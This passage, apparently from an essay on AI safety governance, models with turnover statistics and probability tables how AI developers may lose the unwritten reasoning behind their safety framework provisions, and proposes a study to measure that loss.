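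It is also unclear what keeping 38 percent of a framework's reasoning would mean. In an aircraft plant, the learning-curve formula converts lost experience into extra hours of labour, which an accountant can check. If a framework has fifty provisions, 38 percent could mean that staff can fully explain nineteen of them and have lost the reasons for the other thirty-one. It could also mean that they partly remember the reasons for all fifty, in which case they might recover most of the reasoning in an afternoon's discussion.

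### Counting the people who know a reason

Another approach is to count the people who know the reason for a rule. Suppose three employees know it and nobody has written it down. The company loses the reason when the last of the three leaves, so the estimate requires a rate of leaving. SignalFire's two-year retention figures, 67 percent for OpenAI and 80 percent for Anthropic, can serve as low and high values. If people leave at a constant rate, 67 percent retention over two years means that about 18 percent leave each year (one minus the square root of 0.67), and 80 percent retention means that about 11 percent do.

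After three years, any one of the three has a 45 percent chance of having left at the lower retention rate (1 − 0.67^1.5), and a 28 percent chance at the higher one. If they decide independently, the chance that all three have gone is 0.45³, or about 9 percent, at the lower rate and about 2 percent at the higher. In general,

P = (1 − r^(t/2))^n

where P is the chance that nobody who knew the reason is still at the company, r is the two-year retention rate, t is the number of years and n is the number of people who knew.

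Departures among the scientists who wrote the AlphaFold2 paper provide a rough check on the rate. Nolan reported that 13 of the 29 had left Google DeepMind about five years after publication, which works out at 11 percent a year. They were not safety staff, but like the drafters of a framework, they were a small group of specialists with a shared project.

Several assumptions make the results too optimistic. One is that people leave independently. Tom Hurd, whose company Zeki Data made the AlphaFold2 count, told Nolan that researchers who leave to start companies often bring friends. Employees also follow each other to competitors. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon joined him. If the three people who know a reason always left together, the chance of losing it within three years would be 45 percent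 instead of 9. A weaker tendency to leave together would give a figure in between.

The calculation also assumes that nobody who stays forgets the reason. If each of them has a 10 percent chance of forgetting it each year, the 9 percent becomes 22 percent.

A more serious problem is that each of the three may know only part of the reason. Having three people protects the reason well only if each can explain all of it. If one remembers the danger, another the options that the drafters rejected and the third a crucial assumption, the company loses part of the explanation as soon as any of them leaves. The chance that at least one leaves within three years is 83 percent (1 − 0.55³).

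Other assumptions are too pessimistic. One is that a developer loses everything a person knows on the day they leave, although the ambulance companies kept a little over a third of leavers' experience for three months. Another is that the three people who know the reason never explain it to anyone else.

### When a company breaks up the team

The people who know a reason often work on the same team, so one decision by management can remove them all. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that the company dissolves the team and all its members leave. The chance that the team lasts three years is 0.8³, or 51 percent. Even if it does, there is a 9 percent chance that the three people who knew the reason have left one by one. The chance of losing the reason rises from 9 percent to about 54 percent.

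The table gives the chance that nobody who knew an unwritten reason is still at the company after three years.

| People who knew | 18% leave each year | 11% leave each year | 18% leave, and the team may dissolve | 11% leave, and the team may dissolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 28% | 72% | 63% |
| 2 | 20% | 8% | 59% | 53% |
| 3 | 9% | 2% | 54% | 50% |
| 5 | 2% | 0.2% | 50% | 49% |

Telling two more colleagues the reasoning behind a safety policy greatly reduces the risk of losing it if people leave one at a time. It makes little difference if those colleagues are on the same team and the whole team could leave at once, so it would be better to tell someone in the legal department.

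The 20 percent is an unsourced assumption, and it affects the result more than the retention rates do. Lowering it to 10 percent a year reduces the 54 percent to 34 percent. OpenAI dissolved or split up three safety groups between May 2024 and February 2026, so break-ups are not rare there, but many of their members stayed at the company. The assumption also counts some departures twice, because SignalFire's figures already include people who left when their team dissolved.

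### Transfers, briefings, former staff and records

If a company dissolves a team but keeps its members, the chance that nobody at the company knows the reason goes back down to 9 percent, but the people now responsible for the rule may not know it. Ordinary transfers have a similar effect. If employees move to other teams as often as they leave the company, there is about a 34 percent chance that none of the three is still on the safety team after three years. So in roughly a quarter of cases, nobody on the safety team knows the reason but somebody elsewhere in the company does. OpenAI could be in that position with the former heads of Preparedness who moved to other work.

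The next table shows how other changes affect the result for three people with annual turnover of 18 percent. The percentages in the first column are invented, apart from the starting case.

| Change | People leave one by one | The team may also dissolve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 54% |
| Each person who stays has a 10% chance a year of forgetting | 22% | 60% |
| The team briefs newcomers yearly, so that three people always know | 2% | 50% |
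| Each former employee has a 30% chance of supplying the reason | 3% | 18% |
| There is a 90% chance that staff find a usable record | 1% | 5% |

Briefing newcomers preserves knowledge well when individuals resign but badly when a whole team breaks up, because the newcomers leave too. Briefings need not take much time. Software teams spread knowledge through code review, in which a second developer checks each change before it goes into the program. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) cites two studies, at Google and Microsoft, which found that review doubled the number of files that developers knew. When only a file's authors counted as knowing it, 79 percent of files were at risk from turnover, and the share was lower when reviewers counted too. A safety team could similarly ask someone who did not draft a provision to review its rationale.

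Former employees are a less reliable source than one might expect from the 30 percent figure. According to the Zeki figures, 60 percent of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and a competitor's employees are hard to consult. *Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (2022), which reports interviews with 27 practitioners and managers at three companies, found that developers who leave may be available later to pass on what they know. But temporary absences caused as much trouble as permanent departures, because in both cases the developer was missing when an urgent problem came up. A safety team has the same difficulty if it needs an answer before a launch and the policy's drafter replies the day after.

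Former employees may also have forgotten the reasoning behind a policy. *Virtual Laboratories*, which discusses how people understand old code, argues from experience, without data, that the original writers would be unable to answer most questions about it, since they probably kept few notes on what they tried. *What Developers (Care to) Recall* (Krüger and Hebig, 2020) tested 17 developers on systems they had worked on, and their answers were 80 percent correct on average. The developers did especially well on what a file was for and worse on details, such as which inputs a piece of code needed.

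The two accounts are compatible, because a programmer can remember what a file does long after forgetting its earlier designs. If policy drafters remember their work in the same way, someone who left two years ago could probably still say which danger a rule was meant to address, but might not remember why the team rejected a longer waiting period.

Records are the only measure in the table that brings the risk close to zero in both columns, but the 5 percent figure assumes that a break-up leaves them untouched. If half of all break-ups also put the record out of reach, perhaps because nobody inherits the team's folder, the figure rises to 27 percent. Writing the reason into the rule itself avoids this problem. Trevor Kletz, an expert on industrial accidents, recommended something similar for chemical plants. He wanted every instruction, code and standard to include an account of an accident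 that happened because people had not followed it, according to The Irish Times' *Lessons of industrial accidents soon erased*.

### Predictions that a company could check

If the model is roughly right, a company should lose the reasons behind its safety policies in sudden large losses. Imagine a framework with 100 provisions. If a different group of three people knows the reason for each provision, the company loses about nine reasons over three years, a few at a time. If the same three people know all 100 reasons, the company will probably lose none, but it has a 9 percent chance of losing them all. The average loss is the same in both cases.

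David and Brachet illustrate the same pattern with a hypothetical company whose staff's total experience grows steadily, then drops at once when someone leaves. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* cites earlier research in which software projects with very high turnover could lose up to five times as much knowledge as expected. RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, argues in *Corporate memory matters* (2026) that a company loses some knowledge through ordinary retirement and recruitment, and more when it reorganizes. It connects the fatal Hatfield derailment of 2000 with organizational change, including cuts to track maintenance and poor monitoring of contractors. RSSB's view is expert judgement rather than a measured rate, but it comes from an industry that investigates its failures closely.

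The jumps should also come late when several people know a reason. With three people and the lower retention rate, the chance that all three have left is 0.6 percent after one year, 4 percent after two, 9 percent after three and 25 percent after five. If a company instead lost a constant share of its remaining reasons each year, the largest loss would come in the first year. So a company that tested its staff a year after publishing a framework might find almost nothing missing and wrongly conclude that its reasons were safe from being forgotten.

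A steady decline among teams that had kept all their members would count against this prediction. It would suggest that people were forgetting the reasons, just as the ambulance crews who stayed got out of practice, and that the company should hold refresher meetings before addressing resignations.

Staff should forget the reasons for provisions that nobody discusses sooner than the reasons for those that come up often. A test of this prediction has to count how often staff discuss the reason for a rule, rather than how often they use the rule. A rule about what to do after a theft of model weights might go undiscussed for years if no theft occurs, while the reasons for a biological threshold should stay familiar if the team has argued about several borderline results. Krüger and Hebig found that developers tended to answer best on the kinds of knowledge they considered important, though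 the study had so few participants that the evidence is weak. The reasons for a dull but necessary rule are therefore at particular risk of being forgotten. Some unused rules may be exceptions, since a promise to halt development is dramatic enough for staff to talk about even if the company never has to keep it.

Unwritten reasons should be the most likely to be forgotten, and some parts of a rationale are less likely to be written down than others. *A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale* (Tang, Babar and colleagues, 2005) asked 81 software practitioners how often they recorded different reasons for their designs. The table gives the share who chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale from "never" to "always".

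| What the designer recorded | Often or always |
|---|---|
| Constraints on the design | 83% |
| Assumptions | 79% |
| Benefits | 69% |
| Trade-offs between alternatives | 49% |
| Discarded decisions | 43% |
| Weaknesses of the design | 36% |

Most of these designers recorded their assumptions, but fewer recorded the options they had rejected or the weaknesses of their choice. The most common reason for not keeping records was lack of time or budget, which 60 percent of respondents mentioned. Only 10 percent thought such records were not useful, and one respondent feared starting a long cycle of design review. Tang and colleagues note that the respondents came mainly from the Asia-Pacific region, and that the survey cannot show whether another designer could have understood the records. People who care about documentation may also have been more likely to reply, in which case ordinary practice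 is worse than the survey suggests.

If drafters of safety frameworks behave like software designers, their successors will probably know more about the danger a rule addresses than about the assumptions behind it, and least about the options the drafters rejected. Staff will probably also be able to explain amended rules better than original ones, because the published change logs and California's law both focus on changes.

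### Company-wide rates may not fit safety staff

SignalFire's retention figures cover all employees, but turnover varies by job. At twelve large technology companies, SignalFire (2026) found that about 9 percent of engineers left in a year, compared with about 13 percent of sales and design staff. The figures for AI developers are also fairly old. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, they describe people hired between 2021 and early 2023, before much of these companies' recent growth.

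The true annual departure rate for safety staff could be higher or lower than the model's 11 to 18 percent. If only 9 percent left each year, as with the engineers, the chance of losing all three people within three years would be 1.5 percent. If half left each year, it would be 67 percent. Kokotajlo's estimate implies that OpenAI lost nearly half of its long-term safety researchers in a single year, although a team might not keep losing people at that rate.

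This uncertainty matters a lot if people leave one by one, but less if teams often dissolve, because the risk in the table is 50 percent or more for three people at either of SignalFire's rates. It would therefore be most useful to know how often a developer breaks up a safety team and what share of its members then leave the company. An outsider could collect some of this from professional profiles, but the developer already has it in its staff records.

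### People may work the reason out again

People can sometimes work out the reason for a rule after everyone has forgotten it. A newly hired biologist, for example, can read a threshold for biological weapons and understand the danger without having met the drafters. Knowledge of a subject also seems to last better than knowledge of methods. Krüger and Hebig describe a study by Kang and Hahn in which software developers were more prone to forget working methods than the subject area or the technology.

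Nuclear plant operators have had to recover lost design reasoning on a large scale. American inspectors found that some operators could not produce their plants' design bases, the information that explains what each safety system has to do. Some had changed their plants without fully understanding the original requirements, in ways that could have stopped safety systems from working. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), most reactor operators then started programmes to find out which design documents were missing and to re-create some of them.

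The nuclear case shows that rediscovery is possible but limited. Operators began re-creating documents after inspectors or their own staff had found problems, and they did so selectively. Engineers could recalculate how much cooling a reactor needs because the physics had not changed, but nobody can calculate why a team chose fourteen days over ten if the choice depended on two biologists' other commitments.

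Rediscovering the reason for a rule also takes time. *Structuring Software Architecture Project Memories* points out that people without records have to rethink old decisions and may follow the same paths repeatedly. A safety team might spend a month considering a longer wait before it finds the objection its predecessors found. That delay is tolerable if the team does the work. It is more dangerous if a launch is close and the team deletes the rule instead of working out why it exists.

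Rediscovery should weaken the forecast of forgetting most for the danger behind a rule and least for the rejected options. A study can test this by measuring how well people reconstruct each from the published text alone.

### How to measure the loss

Krüger and Hebig's test of developers' memory is a useful model for such a study. They told the 17 developers only that the study was about understanding programs, so nobody could revise for it. They chose files from each developer's own system and asked about them without letting the developer look at the code. Afterwards, researcher and developer together checked the answers against the system and its change history.

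Checking the answers matters because people judge their own memories poorly. In an earlier study, Krüger et al. (2018) asked 60 open-source developers to rate how familiar they were with a file and used the ratings to test a forgetting curve. In the later interviews, developers lowered their ratings of their own knowledge as they answered questions and noticed what they did not know. A safety team would probably also overrate its understanding of a framework at first.

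Krüger and Hebig found no significant relationship between how correct a developer's answer was and how long ago they had last edited the file. This is mildly encouraging for people who draft a safety framework and stay at the company. But most of the systems were small, and eight of the 17 had only one active developer. Krüger and Hebig also tested developers on their own work, so the results cannot show how much their successors would have known.

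A study of safety frameworks would have to test the drafters' successors. Researchers could start by choosing about thirty provisions, including some that the safety team often discusses and some that it never does. For each provision, they would use drafting memos, comments on earlier versions and interviews with the drafters to record the danger it addresses, the options rejected and the assumptions behind it. The safety team would not see this answer key.

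They would then ask current staff, one at a time and without notice, what each provision is for. They could also ask which alternatives the drafters rejected and what would have to change before the company could safely drop the rule. Each person would answer first from memory and again after an hour with the company's records. If the second answers are much better, the reasons are in the records but staff do not know them. If the second answers are just as poor, the reasons may be missing from the records too, or nobody can find them.

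The same questions should go to safety specialists who have never worked at the company and have only the published framework. Their score shows how much a capable person can work out from the text. Suppose staff and outsiders both identify the danger behind 80 percent of the provisions, but staff identify 60 percent of the rejected options and outsiders only 10 percent. The answers about dangers would then be very little evidence of the company's memory, but most of what staff know about rejected options must have come from inside the company. The marker should not know which group gave each answer, because a confident, invented reason can sound better than a hesitant, correct one.

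Repeating the study every year would show how fast staff lose their advantage over outsiders. Extra rounds before and after a reorganization would test whether the loss comes in jumps. One company is unlikely to have enough reorganizations to study. At the assumed rate of 20 percent a year, five companies would break up about three safety teams in total over three years, so researchers would need to recruit several developers or run the study for many years.

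Asking people the reason for a rule also reminds them that there is one. Someone who can't give the reason may look it up and tell the rest of the team, which is good for the company but biases the next round's results. Researchers could reduce this effect by asking about different provisions each year and leaving some out until the last round.

Companies may not want outsiders to see an answer key that describes possible attacks or embarrassing test failures. Outside review of sensitive engineering records has a precedent. The NRC surveyed six utilities and one supplier of reactor systems for *An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs* (1991) to learn how they managed and documented their design bases. The EU's AI Office could run a similar review, starting with the justifications that companies must already give it under the code of practice. A developer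 could also run the study itself and publish only the scores.

The timing of the first interviews matters most. Researchers can add an unwritten reason to the answer key only while at least one drafter is available and still remembers it. A study that began five years after publication would have to leave out provisions whose reasons had disappeared completely, so it would underestimate the loss. Interviewing the drafters in the month they finish a framework would avoid this and give the company a written record of its reasons, even if nobody ran the rest of the study.
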